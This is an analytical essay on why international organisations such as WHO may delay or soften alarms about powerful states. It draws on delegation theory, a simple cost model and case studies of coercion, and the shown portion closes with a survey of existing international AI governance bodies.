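One disputed week in January 2020 is too little evidence to predict how a secretariat would treat the next great power that wants to avoid an alarm. Research on international organisations helps because it covers the incentives any secretariat faces. Some of it is theory about why governments hand over authority and how they keep control of it. Other studies measure what happens to a country after an alarm, which a Director-General has to anticipate before raising one.

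### Why states delegate and how they keep control

Political scientists often treat an international organisation as an agent and its member states as the principals who hired it. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, which the principals can limit and take back. Two of the reasons they give for why states delegate apply to warnings. A secretariat can build expertise that few governments could afford alone, and people are more likely to believe it than a single government. If a health ministry accuses a neighbour of hiding an epidemic, others may suspect a commercial motive, but an organisation that belongs to all its member states has less to gain from the accusation.

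The principals keep control by writing detailed rules, demanding reports, choosing the agent's leader, setting up other bodies to check its work, and cutting its budget when it displeases them. WHO is subject to all of these, and the choice of leader may be the hardest to observe. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, writes that member states tend not to elect a Director-General who might call them out for bad behaviour, and treats Brundtland as an exception. If she is right, states can exert much of their control years before an outbreak, and no email or recording from the outbreak would show it.

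Alerting is an unusual task to delegate because one of the principals is also the subject of the warning. Before an outbreak, every state gains from a candid secretariat. Once one begins, the affected state may prefer silence while the others still want the warning. The affected state also has a means of control that the other members lack, since it holds the data and can refuse entry.

In *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl argue that anyone who governs through an agent must trade competence against control. A competent agent is hard to control because its competence gives it power, and tight control tends to make an agent less competent. They count credibility as a form of competence, which makes the dilemma especially sharp for an alerting body. A secretariat that spoke only with the affected state's permission would be easy to control, but other governments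 could not tell from its silence whether they were safe.

Haftel and Thompson, in *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), measured the independence of regional economic organisations by how they make decisions, what powers their permanent staff have, and how they settle disputes. WHO would probably score well on staff powers, since its Director-General alone can declare an emergency, and badly on disputes, which mostly go back to the member states. But these scores measure formal independence and leave out who supplies an organisation's data and who pays its staff, so two organisations with the same score could behave very differently under pressure.

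### Whether WHO was designed to fail

The international lawyer Benvenisti (2020) argues in *The WHO* that critics of WHO's response to COVID-19 blamed the wrong party. He thinks WHO made errors of judgement, but the deeper fault lies with the states that designed it.

Benvenisti's argument depends on a distinction between coordination and cooperation. In a coordination problem, such as agreeing on units of measurement, everyone has a reason to follow the rule once it exists, so nobody needs to enforce it. In a cooperation problem, each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, so the rules need monitoring and enforcement. A state that shares a lake, for example, may pollute it while its neighbours pay to treat their sewage. He argues that WHO's founders in the 1940s thought of health mainly as a coordination problem, in which experts would find the right answer and governments would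 follow it, and so gave WHO no means of enforcement. But a government that hides an outbreak, or closes its border to a country that reported one, usually knows what the experts recommend and has a reason to do something else.

Benvenisti adds that pandemics make cooperation especially hard. States cooperate most easily when they deal with a single issue, meet often, and are equally vulnerable. Pandemics involve trade, travel and domestic politics as well as medicine, and some countries are much more exposed than others. Pandemics are also rare, so a government that cheats may not need the others' goodwill again for decades. He cites an American government estimate of a 4% chance of pandemic influenza in any year.

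In his view, a body fit for this task would need impartial regulators, its own sources of information, and ways to monitor and enforce the rules. He argues that states could have created something closer to this when they rewrote the IHR in 2005, but chose not to. Rich countries wanted WHO to use more unofficial information but not to censure their border measures. Poorer countries wanted WHO to keep relying on what they reported and wanted states that blocked trade to be held accountable. The revised rules restricted WHO's use of information and included no sanction against border closures.

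This argument is convincing about enforcement but less so about the 2005 rules as a whole. Those rules gave WHO less freedom than Brundtland had taken during SARS, but much more than the previous rules had granted. Worsnop notes, for example, that they authorised WHO to publicise a state's failure to report. The design of the rules also cannot explain why WHO's speed has varied so much. Under the same basic rules, a Director-General declared an emergency about two weeks after the first notice in 2009 and more than four months after it in 2014.

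WHO's conduct during SARS also suggests that a secretariat can gain more freedom to act than its rules give it. Besides the public criticism of China, Benvenisti describes an ultimatum to its government and teams of experts that WHO sent despite official resistance. He adds that WHO publicly criticised Indonesia in 2003 for refusing to cull infected poultry, and that Indonesia complied. Most member states at first approved of how WHO had handled SARS, but about a year later, in the negotiations over the new IHR, they agreed to restrict the Director-General's autonomy. Both developments fit delegation theory. A secretariat can exceed its mandate while frightened states want it to act, but its authority remains conditional, and states can narrow it once the danger has passed.

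*The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus*, an essay published in the same year in *The American Journal of International Law*, argues that WHO shares five "disorders" with other expert-driven UN organisations. They include too much dependence on states and a reliance on managing violations instead of penalising them. A new alerting body built on the same pattern would probably inherit both.

### What an alarm costs the affected state

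An affected state mainly fears that other countries will shut out its people and goods. The fear is well founded. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991, far more than the outbreak cost in health care and lost work.

Estimates of how many states restricted travel during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, against WHO's advice, differ somewhat. WHO counted 47. Worsnop counted 44 of 194, using newspapers and government documents from March 2014 to January 2015. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, counted 58 of 187. They searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies when they found too little information. Of the 58 states, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, eight demanded a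 medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one barred only citizens of the affected countries. Worsnop writes that her count is lower than others because it covers a different period and leaves out states that imposed only quarantine.

Most of the states that banned entry were not great powers. Rhymer and Speare found 18 of them in WHO's African region and 15 in the Americas, but only one, Romania, in its European region. Australia and Canada also barred entry, though Australia denied that its suspension of visas was a travel ban. WHO did not name the states involved and told Worsnop by email that it had no plans to publish its list of 47. She finds this understandable, because WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation. The secretariat was therefore deferring to the states that responded to an alarm with entry bans, as well as to those that an alarm might harm.

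Worsnop also tested whether the declaration itself provoked the barriers. The Ebola epidemic suited this test because more than four months separated the first report from the declaration on 8 August 2014. Only two states, Gambia and Bahrain, imposed barriers before that date. The other 42 did so on 9 August or later, nearly half of them within two weeks. She then modelled how many states imposed new barriers on each of the 305 days she studied, allowing for the number of cases or deaths. In the two weeks after the declaration, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers than at other times. The effect remained when she allowed for the volume of press coverage. The size of the epidemic was not significantly related to the number of new barriers. States stopped adding barriers about 90 days after the declaration, although the epidemic was still growing.

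Worsnop checked whether rich countries became alarmed in early August and then both pushed WHO to act and closed their borders. Richer states were no more likely than others to impose barriers in those two weeks, but African states were more likely to do so.

Her evidence is strong on timing but weaker on cause, because it concerns a single declaration. Two infected American health workers had gone home for treatment a few days before the declaration, and doctors confirmed the first case in continental Europe on 7 August. A second wave of barriers in mid-October followed the first infection inside the United States, so frightening news could have the same effect without a WHO declaration. Some of the states that acted in August might have closed their borders later anyway, in which case the declaration only brought those barriers forward.

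The pattern was similar in 2009, when 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers over influenza. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments use barriers so that voters cannot accuse them of having done nothing. Most of the bans on pork imports targeted the United States. Washington warned governments to lift these bans, Worsnop writes in the later article, and she found no evidence that it punished any that refused, though the warning may have deterred others. Guinea could not have made such a threat. A powerful state can therefore protect itself from some of the economic damage of an alarm, which gives it less economic reason to want WHO to stay silent. But it can also do more harm to WHO if an alarm angers it.

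Travel companies can also cut countries off. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, which combines a literature review with interviews and an expert meeting at Chatham House, a London policy institute, found that state decisions only partly explained the halt in travel during the Ebola epidemic and that the travel industry's own decisions contributed significantly. An affected state could therefore lose its flights even if every government followed WHO's advice.

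### Whether expected barriers make states hide outbreaks

Governments have a reason to report an outbreak late if reporting it brings punishment. A poor country may also report late because it lacks the laboratories and staff to recognise an outbreak. Worsnop compared these explanations in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delay, in addition to any lack of capacity, which suggests that better laboratories alone would not be enough to make reports prompt.

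A study of meningitis comes closer to a natural experiment, because governments' incentives to report changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses the reports that 54 African countries sent to WHO between 1966 and 2002. After a large outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, which gave their governments more reason not to report. Reports fell after 1988, especially from countries that had recorded relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. In 1996, a mechanism for supplying vaccine gave governments a reason to report. According to the study, countries that had previously not reported meningitis outbreaks then began to report more.

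The number of infections also varies from year to year, so some of these changes in reporting may reflect the disease rather than the incentives. But reporting fell when countries had more to lose by it and rose when they had something to gain, and lack of capacity would not easily explain both changes. The paper concludes that in the long run incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting than help with surveillance.

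Outbreak reporting still depends heavily on capacity. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found that they lacked staff, diagnostic tests and time. They also described political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level. Local officials may fear the national government much as that government fears its trading partners, so information can be lost before the national government has anything to conceal from WHO.

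These studies examine states rather than secretariats, but they make hesitation like Briand's in June 2014 easier to understand. A Director-General may worry that the next government will see what happened to the last one and hide its own outbreak. This concern is legitimate, but it applies to weak states at least as much as to strong ones, so it does not justify treating them differently.

### Quiet diplomacy and what it costs

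The strongest case for quiet diplomacy rests on the fact that WHO has no right to enter a country. If the affected state holds nearly all the information, a public quarrel may leave WHO with nothing useful to tell anyone. Outbreaks last for months, and data that arrive in the third week may save more lives than publicly criticizing the state in the second. Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, and other experts told the Associated Press that a more confrontational WHO might have received no information from China at all in January 2020. Adam Kamradt-Scott, then at the University of Sydney, said that WHO could even have been thrown out of the country.

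Nobody can know whether China would have gone that far. In 2003 WHO criticised China openly and then got better access, but it could also learn from patients in several other places. The argument for keeping quiet is therefore strongest at the start of an outbreak, when the affected state controls almost everything WHO could learn, and weakens as cases appear elsewhere. By 30 January 2020 the virus had reached 18 other countries, so China's cooperation was still valuable but no longer the only way to study it.

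Waiting can also do serious harm when cases multiply quickly, even if the same patience would be harmless in a trade negotiation. The Associated Press calculated from later Chinese data that the outbreak grew between 100-fold and 200-fold from 2 January, when a state laboratory first decoded the virus, to WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January. Not all of that growth was avoidable, and WHO's politeness was at most a small part of the cause.

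The main argument against quiet diplomacy is that a secretariat loses credibility when it makes concessions to keep its access. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of WHO, told The New York Times that WHO puts access to a country first, but "if you do that to the bitter end, you lose soft power." For example, the newspaper's documents on the search for the origin of the virus show that WHO agreed that Chinese scientists would lead the work on the first patients and on the Wuhan market, while its own experts would review their studies and "augment, rather than duplicate" them. WHO gained a place in the investigation, but on terms that gave outsiders little reason to trust the result. Kamradt-Scott, who had explained the danger of pushing China too hard, also thought that Tedros's continued defence of China had "definitely damaged WHO's credibility".

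Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. A secretariat can be polite to a government and still tell everyone else what it doesn't know. In January 2020 WHO could have withheld criticism of China and still said that it lacked the data to judge how the virus spread. China might have resented even that, but it would have been a much smaller provocation than the public rebuke Tanzania had received. Quiet diplomacy is easiest to defend when a secretariat only softens the tone of its warning, and it becomes a more harmful kind of deference when the secretariat also withholds the content.

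### A threshold for speaking

A simple model shows how these pressures could lead a secretariat to treat the same evidence differently depending on which state it concerns. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss that an early warning would avert, F the harm from a false alarm, and C the expected harm from lost access and retaliation. The secretariat incurs C whenever it warns, whether or not the danger is real.

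If it stays silent, it can expect a loss of p × L. If it warns, it can expect to pay (1 − p) × F + C. Warning is the better choice when the first amount is larger, which is when:

p > (F + C) / (L + F)

The numbers in the table are invented. They set L at 100 and F at 20, and change only C.

| Affected state | C | Warn if p exceeds | Decision if p is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 0.20 | Warn |
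| Middling | 20 | 0.33 | Stay silent |
| Strong | 40 | 0.50 | Stay silent |

If the danger has a 30% chance of being real, the secretariat warns the world about the weak state but not the strong one, even if nobody threatens it or lies about the science. If C rose to 100, equal to the loss a warning would avert, the threshold would reach 1 and the secretariat would stay silent even when it was certain of the danger.

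Such silence would often look like delay. Suppose p starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 each week as evidence comes in. The secretariat would warn about the weak state just after the first week and about the strong state just after the fourth. To an outsider, the extra three weeks would look like caution, and the officials could truthfully say they had been waiting for better evidence.

WHO's record does not show this pattern, since its declarations have on average come later for weak states. The model can accommodate that because L also varies. If a fast-moving respiratory virus in a strong state raised L to 300, the threshold would fall from 0.50 to 0.19, slightly below the weak state's threshold in the table. A secretariat that feared a great power could therefore still warn sooner about an outbreak there if the disease was dangerous enough. This makes the model hard to test, because almost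 any delay fits some choice of numbers.

C also combines lost access and retaliation, which deserve different treatment. Losing access harms public health, so even a secretariat that cared only about public health would count it. Retaliation against WHO's budget or its leader matters mainly to the organisation, though budget cuts can damage its other work. Suppose lost access accounts for 10 of the strong state's 40 and retaliation for the other 30. A secretariat safe from retaliation would then have a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.50, and would issue the warning at 0.30.

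The model treats p as given, although the affected state can keep p low by withholding data, which may be safer for that state than making threats. The model also limits the secretariat to warning or staying silent, when a secretariat can also alert governments confidentially or publish a cautious notice. Finally, it counts economic damage only when the alarm is false, although the barriers of 2014 followed a correct alarm.

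The invented figure of 20 may be too low for the harm a false alarm does. Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, told the Associated Press that the public would "completely lose confidence" in a health response after a mistaken announcement. He was defending the time Chinese scientists spent on the genome, but a secretariat has the same worry. The criticism of WHO after the 2009 influenza pandemic made that worry realistic.

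The most important omission is the lasting harm from having stayed silent about a real danger. If this harm is S, the threshold becomes (F + C) / (L + F + S). For the strong state, an S of 60 would lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.33, and an S of 180 would lower it to the weak state's 0.20. S includes the trust that a secretariat loses when people learn what it knew. After that, governments will find its silences less reassuring and may pay less attention to its warnings. A state that got its way by being feared also has a reason to be just as intimidating next time, which raises C in later crises.

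A Director-General has reason to give too little weight to the harm caused by staying silent. Lost access and retaliation can follow within days of a warning, and they fall on the person who issued it. The harm from silence is uncertain and may take years to appear, by which time someone else may be running the organisation.

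## How powerful states have punished or overruled international bodies

A Director-General who fears retaliation has to guess what form it would take and how much harm it would do. The disputes over Ebola and COVID-19 offer little guidance, because nobody has shown that a government carried out a threat against WHO to stop either declaration. Open coercion of other international bodies is better documented. Most of the known cases involve the United States, which funds a large part of the international system and whose disputes with it tend to reach the press.

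### The United States withdraws from WHO

Like WHO, President Trump praised China in January 2020, thanking it on Twitter on the 24th for its "efforts and transparency". WHO's staff had by then spent weeks asking Beijing for data. By April the virus was killing thousands of Americans, and Trump blamed WHO for having trusted China. He halted American funding on 14 April and announced on 29 May that the United States was cutting ties with WHO. According to the Associated Press, about $450 million a year was at risk.

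FDD's *Diplomatic Malpractice* (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank that is very critical of WHO, shows how exposed the organisation was to a loss of American funding. The United States gave it about $893 million in 2018–19, a fifth of its budget. Of that, $656 million, nearly three-quarters, was voluntary. China gave $85 million over the same two years.

*Panel concludes China, WHO should have acted quicker to stop pandemic* (Cheng and Keaten, 2021) describes WHO's agreement to an outside review of its pandemic response as bowing to international pressure. Many governments had wanted the review, so WHO was not conceding to Washington alone. The United States, WHO's largest state donor, remained a member mainly because leaving takes a year. President Trump gave formal notice in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it the following January, before it could take effect.

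The notice period did not prevent the second US withdrawal, which Trump ordered in January 2025 and which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to a *Fact Sheet* from the US health department (HHS). CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the official reasons, including WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from "inappropriate political influence" by its members. WHO (2026) replied that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe.

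The American complaint has some basis, because WHO publicly praised China. But WHO's secretariat could not have avoided this punishment by following the wishes of its main donor, the United States, which was also praising China in January 2020.

The loss of American money has hurt WHO badly. The United States had supplied around 18% of its funding, and in late 2025 WHO expected to lose 2,371 posts by June 2026, GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, reported. People Matters' *Funding crisis hits WHO* lists 9,401 posts in January 2025, so the expected cut was about a quarter of the workforce. Health Policy Watch put the cut at up to 28% and noted that the official count excludes consultants, of whom WHO engaged more than 8,000 in 2024. Support for WHO's emergency fund fell by more than 30% in a year, according to Think Global Health. In May 2026 member states warned that the staff cuts were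 weakening WHO's response to crises, Health Policy Watch reported.

The United States caused only part of this damage. Other governments were also cutting development spending, and Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*, a Reuters report, says that the American withdrawal made an existing crisis worse. The 21% cut to WHO's planned budget for 2026–27 was larger than the whole American share.

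The United States also lost some of its influence by leaving. A state outside WHO cannot vote for the next Director-General or threaten to withhold contributions, although it can still offer to rejoin. The remaining donors can still use their votes and contributions to apply pressure, and WHO's budget now depends more on each donor.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. Its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term was due to end, the member states renewed it by acclamation. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, and less than eight weeks later the member states dismissed him.

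Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records the votes. On 21 March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

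Abstentions had protected Bustani in the Council, where they had the same effect as votes against the motion. In the Conference, the chemical weapons treaty requires a two-thirds majority of only those members that vote for or against, so the 43 governments that abstained could avoid offending either side and still let the dismissal pass. Fewer than half of the 100 states in the tribunal's count voted for it.

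The United States accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and ruining staff morale. The OPCW told the tribunal that some members had doubts about him in 2000 and had renewed his term only because nobody else was available. Bustani said that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on that allegation because he had already won on other grounds, but it found that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at Washington's insistent request.

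Outside the tribunal, Bustani has said he was really dismissed for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let OPCW inspectors in and made an invasion harder to justify. American officials denied this and blamed his management. The judgment establishes that a powerful member could get the head of a technical body dismissed without proof of misconduct or a hearing before an impartial body, but it doesn't settle the motive.

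The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It held that if member states could end an appointment whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. It left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure. It awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, when his term would have ended, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

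The ruling did little to undo the effects of the pressure. The tribunal issued it in July 2003, almost 15 months after the dismissal. By then the OPCW had a new Director-General, and Bustani was not asking for his job back. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the state that had demanded his removal paid at most its share as a member.

Bustani had some of the same formal protections as a WHO Director-General, including a fixed term and a treaty ban on taking instructions from governments. He was in his second and last term, as Chan was in 2014. His case shows that states can threaten to remove a leader even in a final term. This slightly weakens the inference that Chan had no reason to fear losing her office, although no source suggests that anyone threatened to remove her.

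### China's score in *Doing Business*

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the report's data at the Bank's request. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

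From mid-2017 the Bank was asking its member states for more capital, and it needed the agreement of shareholders including China. Chinese officials had been complaining since May that the country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. China fell to 85th in the draft of the next report, which a manager approved for printing on 16 October.

The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the report's managers how China's rank could be improved. The managers replied that the data were accurate. They still tested adding Hong Kong's results to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results did not work, because the same change would have raised other countries' ranks.

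A small group of managers then looked for figures that they could justify changing by citing a "reasonable question". They found three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The changes added nearly one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th, its rank the year before. The Bank published the report on 31 October. A senior manager told the investigators that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations.

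niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* records that Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by 2021, rejected the findings about her role. After a review, the Fund's board kept her in office, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. Kim told the investigators that his aides may have misread his wish to know China's rank as an instruction to raise it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered the changes, but thought his aides were likely trying to do what they believed he wanted.

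Nobody in this account reports a Chinese threat. Chinese officials lobbied, and when the Bank asked China's representative how his government would take a lower rank, he answered that it would not be pleased. Machen and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that Chinese officials acted improperly, since governments often complained about their ranks. The rest of the pressure to change the figures came from the Bank's own managers. This is the clearest documented example of deference to a great power, because the investigators could compare the figures from before and after the change.

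The employees who made the changes were more afraid of their superiors than of China. They told the investigators that they could not challenge an order from the top of the Bank without risking their jobs. The report also had few written rules, so staff had little to cite when they wanted to refuse. This weakness helped powerful countries, but it also let officials favour or penalise others. In the 2020 edition, an official who distrusted Azerbaijan's government had its reforms left out over his team's objections, while changes in favour of Saudi Arabia, a paying client of the Bank's advisory services, moved it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

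The irregularities in Doing Business, one of the World Bank's best-known publications, protected the Bank's relationship with China for a few weeks in 2017. According to the Bank, employees reported them internally in June 2020. The Bank then paused the next edition and ended the report in September 2021.

### The famine alert for northern Gaza

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecasts food crises for governments and aid groups. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set it up in the 1980s and paid contractors to run it, so it isn't an international organisation like WHO, though its analysts were supposed to be neutral. FEWS NET (2024) warned in November 2024 that famine would become the most likely outcome in North Gaza governorate unless far more food got in. On 23 December it published a stronger alert that famine was imminent under a "near-total blockade"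 by Israel, a close American ally.

The American ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, called the alert inaccurate and irresponsible the next day. FEWS NET withdrew it within days at USAID's request (Knickmeyer, 2024, *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*). No source describes a threat to cut the network's funding, but USAID had little need to make one because it funded the work.

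USAID gave a technical reason. It said it had asked FEWS NET to address discrepancies in a draft's population estimates and other data, but that FEWS NET had published without doing so. Lew pointed out that nobody knew how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people in the area had fled in recent weeks. That was a fair concern, because war made northern Gaza very hard to survey.

But the alert seems to have allowed for Lew's objection, since FEWS NET had written that its assessment held even if only 10,000 people remained. FEWS NET forecast between two and 15 hunger-related deaths a day by March. The usual threshold for famine is two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, so that range corresponds to populations of 10,000 to 75,000. Lew's objection therefore affected the expected number of deaths more than the conclusion that there would be a famine. The forecast could still have been wrong for other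 reasons. Scott Paul of the charity Oxfam America criticised Lew for undermining the experts but said that he was not judging the data.

A funder that doubts a forecast can publish its objections and let readers decide, as Lew had already done. By also having the alert withdrawn, USAID made it harder for other governments to weigh the two views. FEWS NET confirmed the retraction and said it expected to publish an updated version in January (Knickmeyer, 2024, *The US says it pushed retraction of a famine warning*).

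The whole FEWS NET network went offline at the end of January 2025. *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) attributes the shutdown to the Trump administration's general halt on foreign aid, so it was not a punishment for the Gaza alert, which had angered the previous administration. FEWS NET resumed in June, and its management was to move to the State Department, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. The shutdown lasted about five months, and FEWS NET's announcement described it as "a brief pause in services".

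The network's coverage has had gaps since then. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that the network has published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the autumn of 2025. In August 2026 it left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries to which Washington had cut aid, out of a regular outlook. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now runs Refugees International, thought the government did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. After aid organisations protested, the department said reports on the three countries would resume in September.

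The Famine Review Committee, a body with several backers, has stood by a similar finding under criticism. It checks famine classifications for the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and aid groups. In August 2025 it found famine in Gaza Governorate, and Israel rejected the finding. The committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) answered later claims about that analysis and repeated that famine conditions had existed there from July to mid-August. No single government was in a position to have the finding taken down. The finding covers a different area and period from the withdrawn alert, so it does not show that the alert was right.

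### The inspectors in Iraq

Before the Iraq war, the United States pressed international inspectors to raise an alarm rather than suppress one, and they would not. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme, and a separate UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Blix wrote in his memoir, *Disarming Iraq*, that Vice-President Dick Cheney had told him and ElBaradei that autumn that Washington was ready to discredit the inspections.

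On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said the American case had relied on inauthentic documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. Blix still had unanswered questions about Iraq's old stocks and had criticised its cooperation in January, but he reported progress and asked for some more months. Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

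ElBaradei was right. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. His report made it easier for other members of the Security Council to refuse to authorise the invasion, but the United States and Britain went ahead without a new resolution.

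The IAEA had advantages that WHO lacked in January 2020. Its inspectors were in Iraq under a Security Council mandate and could visit suspected sites themselves, so they did not have to rely on either Iraq or the United States for their conclusions. France, Russia and Germany wanted the inspections to continue, and their support made it much safer for ElBaradei to contradict the United States than if he had stood alone.

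The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials had listened to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats in search of material against him. Washington failed to find a rival with enough support and dropped its opposition, and the IAEA's board re-appointed him in 2005. Bustani had lost his post in 2002, when 43 governments abstained. The two cases suggest that other member states can protect a leader better than a fixed term can, if enough of them are willing.

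### China's trade measures against Australia

States that support an investigation can also come under pressure. On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the origins and handling of COVID-19. A week later China's ambassador, Cheng Jingye, suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef, and that students and tourists might stay away.

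In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put duties of about 80% on Australian barley. Over the following year it put higher duties on wine and obstructed coal, lobster, timber and other goods. China denied that these measures were punishment. It said the abattoirs had broken labelling and health rules, and that Australian producers had sold barley and wine at unfairly low prices.

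The barley case gives that denial some support, because China had opened its investigation in November 2018, before the pandemic, and the final deadline for a decision fell in May 2020. China also had other grievances, since Australia had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network in 2018 and passed laws against foreign interference. But it is very unlikely that so many unrelated products all happened to break Chinese rules within a few months of the ambassador's interview. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy also gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints that included the call for an inquiry. The call was probably one of several causes, and may have determined the timing.

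Australia did not withdraw its call. The World Health Assembly's resolution of 19 May, which led to the Independent Panel's review, had more than 130 sponsors, and China also accepted it. The resolution was milder than Australia's first proposal, and the Chinese embassy mocked the idea that it vindicated Australia.

The measures hurt individual exporters more than the Australian economy. In September 2021 Australia's treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion in a year, while exports of those goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. China kept buying iron ore, Australia's largest export, because its steel mills needed it. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024. A poorer country with one main export and few other buyers could have suffered far more, and its government would have had good reason not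 to call for an inquiry itself.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Most of these disputes became public because someone refused to give way. If Bustani had resigned when the American representative asked him to, there would have been no vote and no judgment. If FEWS NET had accepted USAID's comments on its draft, the alert might have been weakened or never published, and few outsiders would have known. The changes to *Doing Business*, by contrast, stayed hidden for more than two years, and staff did not raise their concerns with their managers until the official they feared most had left the Bank.

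The public record therefore gives a poor idea of how often pressure works. Suppose that powerful states press 100 organisations, and that 80 give way quietly while 20 resist. If outsiders hear about all 20 disputes but only five of the concessions, they will know of 25 cases, 80% of which involve resistance, although the true share is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the public record would overstate how often organisations resist whenever resistance is more visible than compliance.

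An organisation that nobody pressed leaves no record of pressure, so silence does not prove that pressure was hidden. The *Doing Business* investigators could tell whether there had been pressure because the draft ranking survived. Outsiders have no such draft for most warnings that an organisation softened or never issued.

The known cases are also a poor guide to which states apply the most pressure. Journalists, investigators and courts can get documents and statements from the US government much more easily than from the Chinese government. A simple count would probably show more cases for the United States even if China had pressed international bodies just as often.

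## Where the same pressures would fall on an AI alerting body

As of late November 2026, no international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, and no global treaty obliges a government to tell other states about a dangerous AI incident. If someone used AI to make a pathogen and the disease began to spread, WHO could declare a PHEIC, but its warning would concern the disease, not the AI system. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) found that no existing international institution looked well suited to managing a global AI crisis. No AI alerting body has a record to examine, so one can only ask where the pressures on WHO would fall if states created such a body.

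### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to a global authority on AI risk is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, review existing research and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Their mandate gives them no power to inspect a company or declare an emergency.

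The UN Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any one country. When the Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026, the United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. That objection is about the UN's authority more than the members' honesty. The procedure gives a separate reason to doubt the panel's independence, because governments vote on who will assess a technology that some of them are racing to build.

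The International AI Safety Report, to which scientists from more than 30 countries contribute, is also a review of research. It describes kinds of risk, such as malicious use and malfunction, and would normally cover an incident long after it happened.

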